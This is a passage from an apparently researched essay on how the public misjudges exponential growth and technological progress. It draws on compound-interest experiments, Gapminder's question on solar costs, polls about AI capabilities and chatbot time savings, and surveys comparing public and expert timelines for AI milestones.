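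Those medians correspond to a θ of 0.37 and an α of 0.15 at the lower rate, and a θ of 0.61 and an α of 0.006 at the higher one. Almost the same people answered both questions, so neither parameter is a fixed trait that researchers could measure once and apply to any technology. Still, θ changes far less than α, because Levy and Tasoff's mixture works in units of the final quantity. When the compound answer is a million, even 1% of it is larger than the whole straight-line part.

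The median answer had a log error of −0.95 when the series grew 9% a day and −4.2 when it grew 26% a day. Two-thirds of the students guessed too low at 9%, and nine-tenths did at 26%. When asked afterwards, 83% thought that most of the other participants had guessed too low on the faster-growing question.

### Bank accounts growing at 10% to 500%

Savings are a cleaner test than infections, because people know that epidemics end. The question about $1 in a bank account comes from an experiment by Meikle, who assigned each of 455 Americans on Mechanical Turk one of six interest rates, from 10% to 500% a year. Participants saw the balance after each of the first three years ($1.10, $1.21 and $1.33 in the 10% version), then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years. They had to rely on intuition, without a calculator or scratch paper, and each earned 20 cents.

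At 10%, an ordinary growth rate, 61% of people guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. About four in ten therefore did not underestimate over 20 years, and Meikle's statistical test could not quite rule out an even split. At 25%, the shares guessing too low were 80% and 88%. At 50%, nearly everyone guessed too low for 20 years and all 82 people did for 40. At the three highest rates, the share stopped rising and stayed between 92% and 99%.

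Meikle predicted that people would become less accurate as the interest rate and the period increased, and concluded that they did because the median absolute error rose every time. At 20 years, it was $3.73 for an account earning 10% and $3.66 quadrillion for one earning 500%. But absolute errors grow with the balance anyway, so only log errors can show whether people became less accurate, at least for the lower rates.

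Meikle doesn't give the median guesses, but they can be approximated by subtracting the median error from the true balance. At 10% for 20 years, for example, the true balance of $6.73 minus the median error of $3.73 is $3.00, exactly the straight-line answer. The next table uses these approximate guesses and shows the steady growth rate that would produce each one.

| Growth rate | Years | True balance | Typical guess | Log error | Rate implied by the guess | θ |
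|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | $6.73 | $3 | −0.81 | 5.6% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 40 | $45.26 | $12 | −1.33 | 6.4% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 20 | $86.74 | $21 | −1.42 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 25% | 40 | $7,523 | $50 | −5.01 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 20 | $3,325 | $40 | −4.42 | 20% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 40 | $11.06 million | $135 | −11.31 | 13% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 20 | $1.05 million | about $19,000 | about −4.0 | about 63% | about 0.29 |

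An absolute error does not show whether a guess was too low or too high. An error of $3.73 could come from a guess of $3 or $10.46, and 39% of the people in that group did not guess too low, so the median guess may have been somewhat different from $3. At 50% this hardly matters, because almost nobody guessed too high. Several of the recovered guesses are round sums, such as $3, $12 and $50, which suggests that they are real people's answers.

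At the highest rates, the published errors are rounded too coarsely to show what people typically guessed. The true balance after 20 years at 250% is about $76.1 billion, and Meikle gives the median error to the nearest $10 million, so a typical guess of $1 would produce the same published figure as one of $800,000. Even for the 100% account, the typical guess could have been anywhere from about $14,000 to $24,000.

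Meikle's claim about growth rates holds for rates up to 50%. The typical guess of the balance after 20 years was too low by a factor of about two at 10%, four at 25% and 83 at 50%. But at 100% the factor was between 44 and 77, smaller than at 50% even though the balance was 300 times larger. People may be more familiar with repeated doubling than with repeated multiplication by one and a half. With only about 80 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

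By Stango and Zinman's measure, θ, the 20-year guesses do not get steadily worse. The values are 0.42, 0.32, 0.55 and about 0.29. People who ignore the same fraction of the growth miss by a larger factor when there is more growth. The growing log errors matter to anyone who acts on the forecasts, but they don't show that fast growth is harder to understand than slow growth.

If someone misjudged the growth rate by the same amount throughout, doubling the number of years would also double the log error. Between 20 and 40 years, the error less than doubled on the 10% account but rose by factors of about 3.5 and 2.6 on the 25% and 50% accounts, so on those two accounts people did worse over 40 years than a constant misjudgment of the rate would explain. The guesses for the 50% account are especially odd because, in the typical guess, the dollar grew by a factor of 40 in the first 20 years and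 little more than three in the next 20, while the true factor is 3,325 in both periods.

Most of these guesses are higher than straight-line growth would give. Simple interest on the 50% account would bring it to $11 after 20 years and $21 after 40, while typical guesses were $40 and $135. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011), by contrast, most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line. The first three balances in Meikle's question may have helped, because they show that each year adds more than the last. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people who guessed the coronavirus totals for five past days also produced nearly a straight line, which was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People's guesses therefore follow a straight line in some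 experiments, but in others they did better than that, and the Leiden students did worse.

### Expecting a trend to slow

People may also forecast too little growth because they doubt that it will last. Trend damping is psychologists' term for the tendency to continue a trend less steeply than the data warrant. *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a tendency to underestimate both how much rising trends will rise and how much falling trends will fall. Unlike exponential growth bias, trend damping can also affect straight-line trends. One explanation is that, in people's experience, few things grow unchecked and many exponential trends turn out to be the early part of an S-curve.

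Damping can make forecasts more accurate, as an example from the pandemic shows. Fansher and colleagues begin with official US figures of 75 cases on 1 March 2020 and 7,038 on 18 March, and ask how many there would be by 8 April. Cases had grown by about 31% a day. Anyone who correctly continued that rate would have forecast 1.9 million cases, more than four times the confirmed total of a little over 400,000. Someone who misread the growth as 22% a day would have been about right.

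Experiments with plotted data help to separate doubt about a trend from misperception of it. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by giving a number. People continued straight trends precisely and with little bias, but went too low on exponential trends when the points were noisy. If they had damped every trend out of habit, they would have gone too low on the straight ones as well. The errors on the noisy curves are partly excusable, because scattered points make a curve hard to distinguish from a straight line.

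In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each extrapolated 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the graph had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was well advanced. When the scale was logarithmic, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line, their predictions were close to the target. If they had expected the epidemic to slow soon, those predictions should have been lower too, so most of the error on the ordinary graphs probably came from difficulty continuing a curve.

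The experiments in which people extrapolated year by year suggest the same. Someone who expects growth to slow would use a smaller multiplier for each successive year, but Wagenaar's participants used a low multiplier from the start and didn't change it.

Some low answers don't reflect a belief about growth. On 28 March 2020, Fansher and colleagues asked 1,198 Americans to predict the country's total number of COVID-19 cases three, six and nine days later. They excluded 400 people for impossible forecasts, mostly below 1,000. The country already had around 100,000 cases, and a running total can't fall. Some people may have thought the question was about new cases. Including these answers would have produced a very large apparent bias, much of it due to a misunderstood question. The researchers also removed a few people's forecasts of more than ten times the latest figure.

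How much damping is reasonable depends on the quantity. None is reasonable for a bank account with a guaranteed rate, but even a straight-line forecast can be reasonable for a technology, because straight-line growth slows in percentage terms. A machine that improves by 10% of its original performance each year gains 10% in the first year but only 3.4% in the twentieth. Someone who predicts that it will reach three times its original performance in 20 years may simply expect its percentage growth to slow by two-thirds.

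The $40 guess is harder to defend. Suppose it were a forecast that a machine initially improving by 50% a year would become 40 times better. That forecast would be right if the machine's performance followed an S-curve with a ceiling of about 41 times its original level. Growth would have to start slowing substantially after nine years and almost stop by the twentieth. Some technologies level off like that, but transistors did not.

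In Farmer and Lafond's cost records, trends slowed only a little, and only after about 11 years, which supports mild damping at most. The typical 20-year guess in Meikle's experiment would imply treating 25% growth as 16% for the next decade, a larger reduction than these records justify.

In the purest laboratory tasks, researchers give participants the growth rate and how long the growth lasts. People forecasting a real technology have to estimate both, and mistakes in either can make the forecast too high or too low. For example, someone might believe a technology is improving by 50% a year when the true figure is 20%. If this person also underestimates compounding as much as Meikle's typical participant, they will predict that the technology will be 40 times better in 20 years, which is close to the 38 times it will reach if progress continues at 20%.

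## Surveys: what people think technology can already do, and how fast it has improved

Researchers can check judgments about the present and the past immediately, but they can't check a forecast for 2040 until that year. They still need to know the correct answer, and it is often harder to establish what a machine can already do than to calculate compound interest.

### Twelve tasks for machines

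Meikle's 2017 survey about 12 tasks for machines had this difficulty. Participants gave the year in which machines had done or would do each task, or wrote "never". Meikle judged that machines had clearly done four of the tasks and clearly not done another four, and that the remaining four were debatable.

The median answers for the four tasks machines had already done were all too late. Meikle dated the first machine victory over a human in an image-matching contest to 2015, but the median answer was 2020. For beating a professional poker player and for scanning legal documents for errors, Meikle's date was 2017 and the median answer was again 2020. The largest gap was for identifying types of cancer in patients, which Meikle dated to 2016, while the median answer was 2030. The share of people who thought machines would never do the task was 5% for legal documents, 7% for poker, 10% for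 image matching and 15% for cancer.

Among the disputed tasks, the median answer was 2025 for translating as well as a person, and 2030 for producing music, news articles and computer programs that 100 random people would judge as good as human work. About 30% said "never" for music and for news, and 15% for translation and for programs. Among tasks that machines had clearly not done, the median was 2030 for hosting a game show and 2050 for organising a fundraiser. Most participants thought machines would never write a blockbuster screenplay or found a religion.

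The cancer date is doubtful, so the answer that looks like the worst mistake in the survey is also the hardest to mark as wrong. The date appears to rest on a 2016 television report, which Meikle describes elsewhere in the dissertation. A cancer centre at the University of North Carolina had given Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, data on 1,000 patients. In 99% of cases Watson chose the treatments that the doctors had chosen, and in 30% it found another that they had missed. These results don't show that a program could identify the type of cancer by 2016, because choosing a treatment is a different task. Some other program may have been able to do it by then.

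The other three dates depend on how people read the task. The program Libratus beat four poker professionals over 20 days in 2017, but a weaker program could have beaten a professional in a single game before then with lucky cards. A spellchecker could find some errors in a legal document decades ago. The date for image recognition could be later, because winning a contest with a fixed set of pictures doesn't mean that everyday software recognises images as well as people do. A participant who took "able to" to mean reliable everyday use could defend an answer of 2020.

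People who vaguely thought "about now" may have chosen 2020 because it was the nearest round number to the date of the survey. Meikle also collected 90% ranges, which could have shown whether people who said 2020 thought 2016 was possible, but the reported results for this survey include only the medians and the share of "never" answers. Rounding can't explain the "never" answers, but carelessness might explain some of them, since two of the 32 people in Meikle's pilot study misunderstood one of the instructions.

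A more serious problem is that the median answer for every task was either a future year or "never". Someone who knew nothing about AI and named a future year every time would have done just as well. The list included nothing machines had mastered long before, such as beating the world chess champion, so it couldn't distinguish people who underrated machines from people who assumed the question was about the future. Participants did put the tasks in a sensible order, with contests and document checks first and screenplays near the end. The survey therefore supports the modest claim that people were probably a few years behind on what machines could do in 2017.

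### From a yearly rate to a total

News reports usually give growth as a yearly percentage, so people have to compound it over many years to judge the total change. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, tested this ability in four experiments. One question was how much national income would rise in 25 years if the economy grew by 5% a year. The correct answer is 238.64%. According to results quoted from the paper by Econlib (2009), an economics website, between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants answered too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half the true figure and double it.

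Those numbers imply that about three-quarters of participants answered below 119%, which is half the true figure. Most people would have been more accurate if they had ignored compounding and simply added 5% 25 times, which gives 125%. The error is smaller when measured by the level of income instead of its growth. Someone who answered 119% thought that income would reach 2.2 times its starting level, which is 35% below the correct answer of 3.4 times.

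Marginal Revolution's *Estimating Economic Growth* (2009) gives a shortcut that almost removes the error. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. At 5%, income would double in about 14 years and quadruple in 28, so after 25 years it should have a little more than tripled.

The Econlib post treats the result as evidence that non-economists are too pessimistic about the economy, but its author also wondered whether people would make the same mistake about the growth of algae. The experiments suggest they would. When Christandl and Fetchenhauer presented the problem as a financial investment, answers improved only slightly, so most of the error had little to do with pessimism about the economy. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Experts also underestimated growth, though by less, and the researchers traced the low answers to unsuitable calculation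 methods.

People may also give a lower figure because a question covers a long period. *Non-Additivity of Subjective Expectations over Different Time Intervals* (2025) compared people's expectations for ten years of share prices with their expectations for two shorter periods that made up the same ten years. The ten-year figure was closer to zero than the sum of the other two. In *Measuring Long-Run Expectations that Correlate with Investment Decisions*, Haan, Sun and colleagues (2025) also got more pessimistic forecasts when they asked for total growth over ten years than when they asked for the yearly average. The totals better predicted who invested in shares, so people seem to act on their low figures. If the same holds for technology, a survey about total progress over several decades will make the public look more pessimistic than one about yearly progress.

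### How far the cost of solar power has fallen

The best-documented question about a real technology comes from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests what the public knows about the world. Gapminder (2021) asked people in the United Kingdom how the cost of energy from solar panels had changed since 1980, and offered three answers. The last column of the table shows how much the cost would have fallen each year, over 40 years, if each answer were true.

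| Cost compared with 1980 | Share who chose it | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 21% | 10.9% |
| 21% | 37% | 3.8% |
| 41% | 42% | 2.2% |

The most popular answer implies that solar energy got cheaper about as slowly as milk and electric cookers did in Farmer and Lafond's records.

Gapminder's calculation combines two different measures. The price of solar panels fell to 7% of its 1980 level by 2010, and the cost of solar electricity fell to 16% of its 2010 level by 2020. Multiplying the two gives about 1%, but this is imprecise because panels are only part of the cost of solar electricity. Even so, the cost fell so steeply after 2010 that 1% is the closest of the three options if solar electricity became at least about a third cheaper between 1980 and 2010. A single series of panel prices, which fell from $35.01 per watt in 1980 to $0.38 in 2019, also gives 1%.

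The answer options are a bigger weakness. Both wrong options understate the fall, so nobody could overestimate it, and people who are unsure tend to avoid the most extreme option. Gapminder's *How many people in the world have some access to electricity?* has the same flaw. Only 22% correctly chose 80%, the highest of the three options. The true figure was at least 89% in 2015 and was already around 71% in 1990.

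People do badly on Gapminder's questions in general, not only on those about technology. Gapminder (2017) found that people in 14 rich countries answered an average of 2.2 out of 12 questions correctly, or 18%, while blind guessing would have averaged four. The share who got the solar question right, 21%, is no worse than that average. Gapminder is also looking for misconceptions rather than trying to measure average knowledge.

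Other research suggests that people are poor judges of past change in general. Diep (2025), in *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, asked 644 Americans how 13 features of society, such as unemployment and violent crime, had changed during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Most people got the direction right for only five. They did better over six months than over a year, and better when they could type any number than when they had to use a slider. With solar power, the direction is seldom in doubt, but people misjudge the size of the change.

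Gapminder argues that people miss rapid price falls because they rarely have to choose a source of power. But people can also misjudge the prices of things they buy. Christandl (2008), in *How Economic Laypeople Perceive Economic Growth and Inflation*, questioned 307 people about eight products before and after Germany raised its value-added tax in 2007. Two months after the increase, they thought prices had risen by 5.0% for the products it affected and by 5.5% for the others. Christandl concluded that they were relying on their expectations and had not noticed the actual prices.

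People can know that a technology is cheap now without knowing how far its price has fallen. Deiseroth's *Poll* reports a survey of American voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. When asked for the cheapest source of energy today, 28% named solar, 17% natural gas and 5% coal. Almost half put solar in the top two. These voters may have been no better than the British respondents at estimating how far solar's price has fallen since 1980, but today's price matters more to someone deciding whether to install panels.

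Batteries would make a good second test. According to Our World in Data (2024), their cost fell by more than 90% in a decade, about as fast as that of solar power, while the cost of onshore wind fell by 70%. But comparable surveys about batteries or computing are hard to find, and one question about solar panels is not enough to conclude that the public underestimates every fall in cost.

### What people believe about today's AI

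Pollsters ask Americans how they feel about AI much more often than what they think it can do. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), for example, 64% chose "too fast". They were judging whether the pace is welcome, and someone could give that answer while greatly underestimating how fast AI is developing.

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). This suggests that about half the public had underestimated how fast AI would develop, although people's memories of their own expectations are unreliable. The poll doesn't show whether their expectations are now accurate.

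Other answers give only indirect evidence. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 56% of respondents in the same poll were confident they could tell AI-generated video from real video. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 voters a few weeks earlier, 60% were confident they could spot AI-generated content, the same share as in June 2025. Anyone who is wrongly confident is underrating what AI can produce, but neither poll showed people any examples, so we don't know how many were wrong.

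Trust is also a poor guide to what people think AI can do. Only 21% of people in the Quinnipiac poll trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time. The rest may think AI makes many mistakes, or they may distrust the companies that build it. People also don't always act on their doubts. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a May 2026 Morning Consult poll in which more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

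Many people have little experience to base a judgment on, but estimates of how many vary. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 51% of adults did not use chatbots, down from 66% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. In the Morning Consult poll, a third had never used one. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May, 65% had used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Three months of growth could hardly explain the whole gap between that figure and Pew's, so some of it probably comes from differences in the samples or question wording.

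Even regular users may see little of what the most advanced systems can do. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters said AI was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives, and 12% said it was very useful. The poll came within weeks of METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. Both findings can be correct, since most people never need such long programming tasks done.

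### How much time a chatbot saves

People expect too much of AI on small everyday tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. The researchers then timed other people doing the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot.

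| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged well how long the tasks would take without AI. Almost all of their error came from the tasks done with AI, which took twice as long as they had predicted. The time AI actually saved was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. They spent about 49 seconds writing their requests and 38 dealing with the replies.

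Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, with 1,237 participants and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. People expected the chatbot to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved no time overall. It saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks, and it clearly helped with summarising a long article, editing a long text and finding ten synonyms for "enjoy". On a logic problem, people expected to save more than two minutes but took almost two minutes longer, partly because the model's answers were long and hard to follow.

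Mostly the same team ran both studies, with nearly identical tasks, so the second adds less support than an independent replication would. Both studies focus on speed, but a chatbot can be worth using for other reasons. In the second study, the researchers discarded 6.3% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or careless, compared with 4.0% from people using AI. People who used the chatbot also found that the tasks took less effort, which may be why others expect it to be quicker.

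The participants may have correctly judged that a chatbot can add 27 and 56 but forgotten that they would have to type the question and read the answer. GPT-4o took only about three seconds to reply, so even an instant model would have saved them very little time. The same person can therefore believe, wrongly, that no machine can do some difficult job and that a chatbot will speed up a trivial one. People can make both mistakes because they seldom see the limits of the best systems, while the time saved on a trivial job depends mostly on how long an ordinary chatbot takes to use.

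Using AI more doesn't seem to help people judge how much time it saves. In another experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who had just done two tasks with a chatbot were more inclined to think that it would save time on easy tasks than people who had worked alone. They also chose to use it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. In the 1,237-person study, frequent AI users misjudged the time saved about as much as everyone else.

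Both mistakes could also come from a single rule of thumb, that AI cuts the time for any task by about the same percentage. On average, people in the first study expected a cut of 58%. Someone who applied that figure to a job that takes four hours by hand but only 20 minutes with AI would expect it to take an hour and 40 minutes with AI, five times the actual time. For a sum that takes 10 seconds to do mentally and 20 with a chatbot, they would expect the chatbot to take about four seconds, a fifth of the actual time. The studies can't test this explanation for long jobs, because none of their tasks took more than a few minutes.

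## Surveys: when people expect machines to reach milestones

If people underestimate exponential growth, they should expect machines to reach milestones later than they really will. Meikle tested this in 2017 by asking each of 388 Americans about either machines that could do most human professions or a program that could pass a one-hour Turing test. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and their dates were no later than those of AI experts.

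| Milestone and group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most professions, public | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Most professions, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test, public | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

The public and the experts gave similar dates for when the milestones would have a 10% chance of being reached. They differed most on the dates for a 90% chance, which the public put 20 to 25 years earlier. The public's 10% and 90% dates were only 30 to 34 years apart, compared with more than 50 years for the experts, so the public differed mainly in being more confident.

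The experts answered years before the public did. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), asked 550 AI experts the question about professions in about 2013, and 170 replied. The Turing test dates came from only 21 people, surveyed in 2009. By 2017 a program had beaten one of the world's best Go players, so the public had seen progress that the experts hadn't seen when they answered. Meikle also lacked the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were due to chance.

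Programs have since passed a shorter Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young internet user, but 36% of the time without a role. Meikle's question specified an hour, which gives a judge far longer to find a weakness, and no one-hour experiment is as well known as this one. The five-minute result makes the public's 2030 look more likely than the experts' 2040. But if a program passed the one-hour test in 2028, the date would fall between the 10% and 50% dates of both groups, so neither would have been badly wrong.

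### Driverless cars and atomic trains

The public expected driverless cars to cover 90% of miles driven in America by 2055, while Stuart Russell expected this between 2025 and 2030. Meikle took the gap as a sign that the spread of driverless cars might surprise the public.

Driverless cars have so far spread much more slowly than Russell expected. By September 2025, Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, had counted 127 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total for all years was about 0.004% of a single year's driving.

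The public's date looks somewhat better for now, but it's too early to say that it was closer. The midpoint between 2030, the later end of Russell's range, and the public's 2055 is the middle of 2042, so 2030 will be closer if driverless cars reach 90% before then. If they covered 100 million miles in 2025 and that figure doubled every year, they would reach 90% of American driving in about 2040. But few industries double for 15 years in a row, and the average American car is more than 12 years old, so the old cars would take a long time to disappear even if every new one drove itself.

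Meikle's two surveys suggest that people expected machines to do most human professions 15 years before driverless cars replaced ordinary ones on the roads, even though driving is a profession. People may have answered the question about professions by thinking about what machines could do, and the question about cars by thinking about how quickly Americans would replace theirs. Russell's prediction may have been too early partly because the question was about use, and a researcher's expertise is mostly in what the technology can do.

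The public has also expected far too much of some technologies. In 1949, Gallup asked Americans what would happen in the next 50 years. Nearly nine in ten expected a cure for cancer, and more than six in ten expected trains and aeroplanes to run on atomic power. Only about 15% thought people would reach the moon, which happened 20 years later. Whether the public appears to overestimate or underestimate progress therefore depends on which technologies a survey covers.

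### Dates for human-level AI

Larger surveys also found that the public expected human-level AI sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a survey in which 2,000 American adults estimated the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2026, while the same method gave 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

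The researchers had been asked about a harder milestone, machines that outperform all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this difference explains a gap of 35 years, partly because the public gave similar answers in a pilot that used another definition. But the pilot described machines with the intelligence of an average human, so it didn't test the harder milestone.

People with a degree in computer science or engineering gave about the same probabilities of human-level AI by 2028 and 2038 as everyone else, but their median for 2068 was 73%, compared with 88% for people without such a degree. In another survey that GovAI cites, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, readers of a news article about AI gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2039, while experts gave the same chance by 2061.

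The public gave an even chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2026. That year is almost over, and machines still can't do some of those tasks, including plumbing and nursing. The date was too early, though an even chance allows for that. The experts' date of 2061 may prove too late. Futures of Intelligence (2026) reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that can do all tasks.

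More recent surveys of the public are harder to compare with these. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The pollsters distinguished "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across many kinds of work, from "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. Most respondents expected both, but they expected superhuman AI much later, and few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to it. Yet the pollsters had just told them that many AI researchers believe the transition could take months or weeks. Either respondents didn't believe those researchers or the description made little impression on them.

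The poll was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI and published the results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Respondents read about the benefits and dangers of each kind of AI before they chose a date. Their options ran from "already exists" through five ranges of years to "never". A respondent who had no idea and picked an option near the middle would seem to expect the technology within three to ten years.

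The public gives later dates than experts for some milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey described earlier, the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the AI experts did, and the superforecasters gave an even earlier date than the experts, 2028. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the opposite order for when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public said 2031, the experts 2032 and the superforecasters 2033.

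Experts and the public sometimes agree. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from the same institute's monthly panel, found that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027. The public's estimate was similar. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written so that a computer could check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

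Whether the public expects AI advances earlier or later than experts do therefore depends on the milestone. The public tends to predict earlier dates for broad milestones, such as machines that can do everyone's job, but predicted a much later date for the one that requires some knowledge of how researchers test AI. People who have never seen an eight-hour programming task may pick a date that sounds far enough away.

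### How the question changes the date

Researchers can ask for the year in which a milestone becomes 50% likely, or for the probability that it happens by a given year. A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions, but survey results can differ by decades depending on which one is used.

The pilot that GovAI describes took place on Mechanical Turk in July 2017, the year of Meikle's survey. Participants gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027 and a 62% chance by 2037, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2030. Meikle's participants, who came from the same platform and were given a similar definition, named 2040. Asking for probabilities seems to have made the estimate about ten years earlier.

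Among AI researchers, the effect was reversed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Some gave the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Those who gave years had timelines 57% shorter. At that ratio, if the first group's answers implied 50 years, the second group's would be 21 or 22.

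One explanation for the difference is that people who have no idea how likely something is often say "50%". If the earliest date they are asked about is ten years away, as it was in both of the GovAI surveys, these people will seem to expect human-level AI within a decade. Researchers have firmer views about what is possible in ten years and are less likely to answer this way. Nobody has tested this explanation on these surveys. If it is right, the public's date of 2026 came partly from using 2028 as the first year in the question.

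Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tried both wordings in one survey. In May 2024 they asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Members of the public who had to name years gave medians of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Those who had to give probabilities said 5% for the present, 30% by 2034 and only 60% by 2100, which is 25 years after the other group's median year for a 90% chance.

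Much of the conflict probably comes from people who think it may never happen. The public's median probability for "never" was 25%. Someone who gives that answer can't name a year by which the chance will be 90%, because they think the chance will never exceed 75%. But the question about years didn't accept "never" as an answer. The wording mattered less at the 50% mark. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the dates at which the curves reached 50% didn't differ significantly between the two wordings, or between the public and the researchers.

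A few extreme answers also had a large effect on the means. The median date for an even chance was 2050 for both the public and researchers, but the mean was 2179 for the public and 2101 for researchers. Reporting only the means would have put the public's date 78 years later than the researchers'.

Asking people for a guess, without mentioning probability, can produce much earlier dates. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, asks Americans to guess how many years from now robots or AIs will be sentient. The median answer in 2023 was five years, or 2028, according to the institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*. A year later, the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave AI an even chance of having subjective experience by 2050. Philosophers use "sentience" and "subjective experience" to mean nearly the same thing, but other people may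 call a program sentient merely because it talks like a person. Neither forecast will be easy to check, because researchers disagree about how to tell whether a machine feels anything.

Small changes in the milestone can affect answers even more, including experts' answers. Futures of Intelligence reports that in the 2023 researcher survey, the date for an even chance was 2047 when the question was about machines doing all tasks, and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why occupations would last another 69 years after machines can do every task in them. Respondents may have been thinking about laws, customs and customers who prefer human workers, or they may not have noticed how closely the questions were related.

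An expert date may also depend on a condition that newspapers leave out. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists. It defined this as a commercial system that is better than nine in ten professionals at nearly all office work and costs no more than five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance and expected it in 2050 if it happened before 2100. Because the 2050 date assumes that condition, the overall chance by then is below 50%. The experts' other answers imply that it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

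People may also agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% therefore called both likely. Most of them were probably judging each statement separately, although it is possible to lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than you are.

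Bryson Gillette found a similar mismatch. Very few people chose "never" when asked when superhuman AI would arrive, but 23% said something would prevent it when asked how its development would turn out. Self-described experts in the poll were also a poor substitute for people who knew the subject. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 36% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 15% of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do.

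### Whether people have brought their dates forward

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and gave many people their first conversation with a capable AI. If they had underestimated the technology, their expected dates should have moved closer. In the Sentience Institute's survey, the median expected time until sentient AI did shorten between 2021 and 2023. The institute repeated the survey in late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) summarises the results so far, stating that Americans expect sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence within two to five years.

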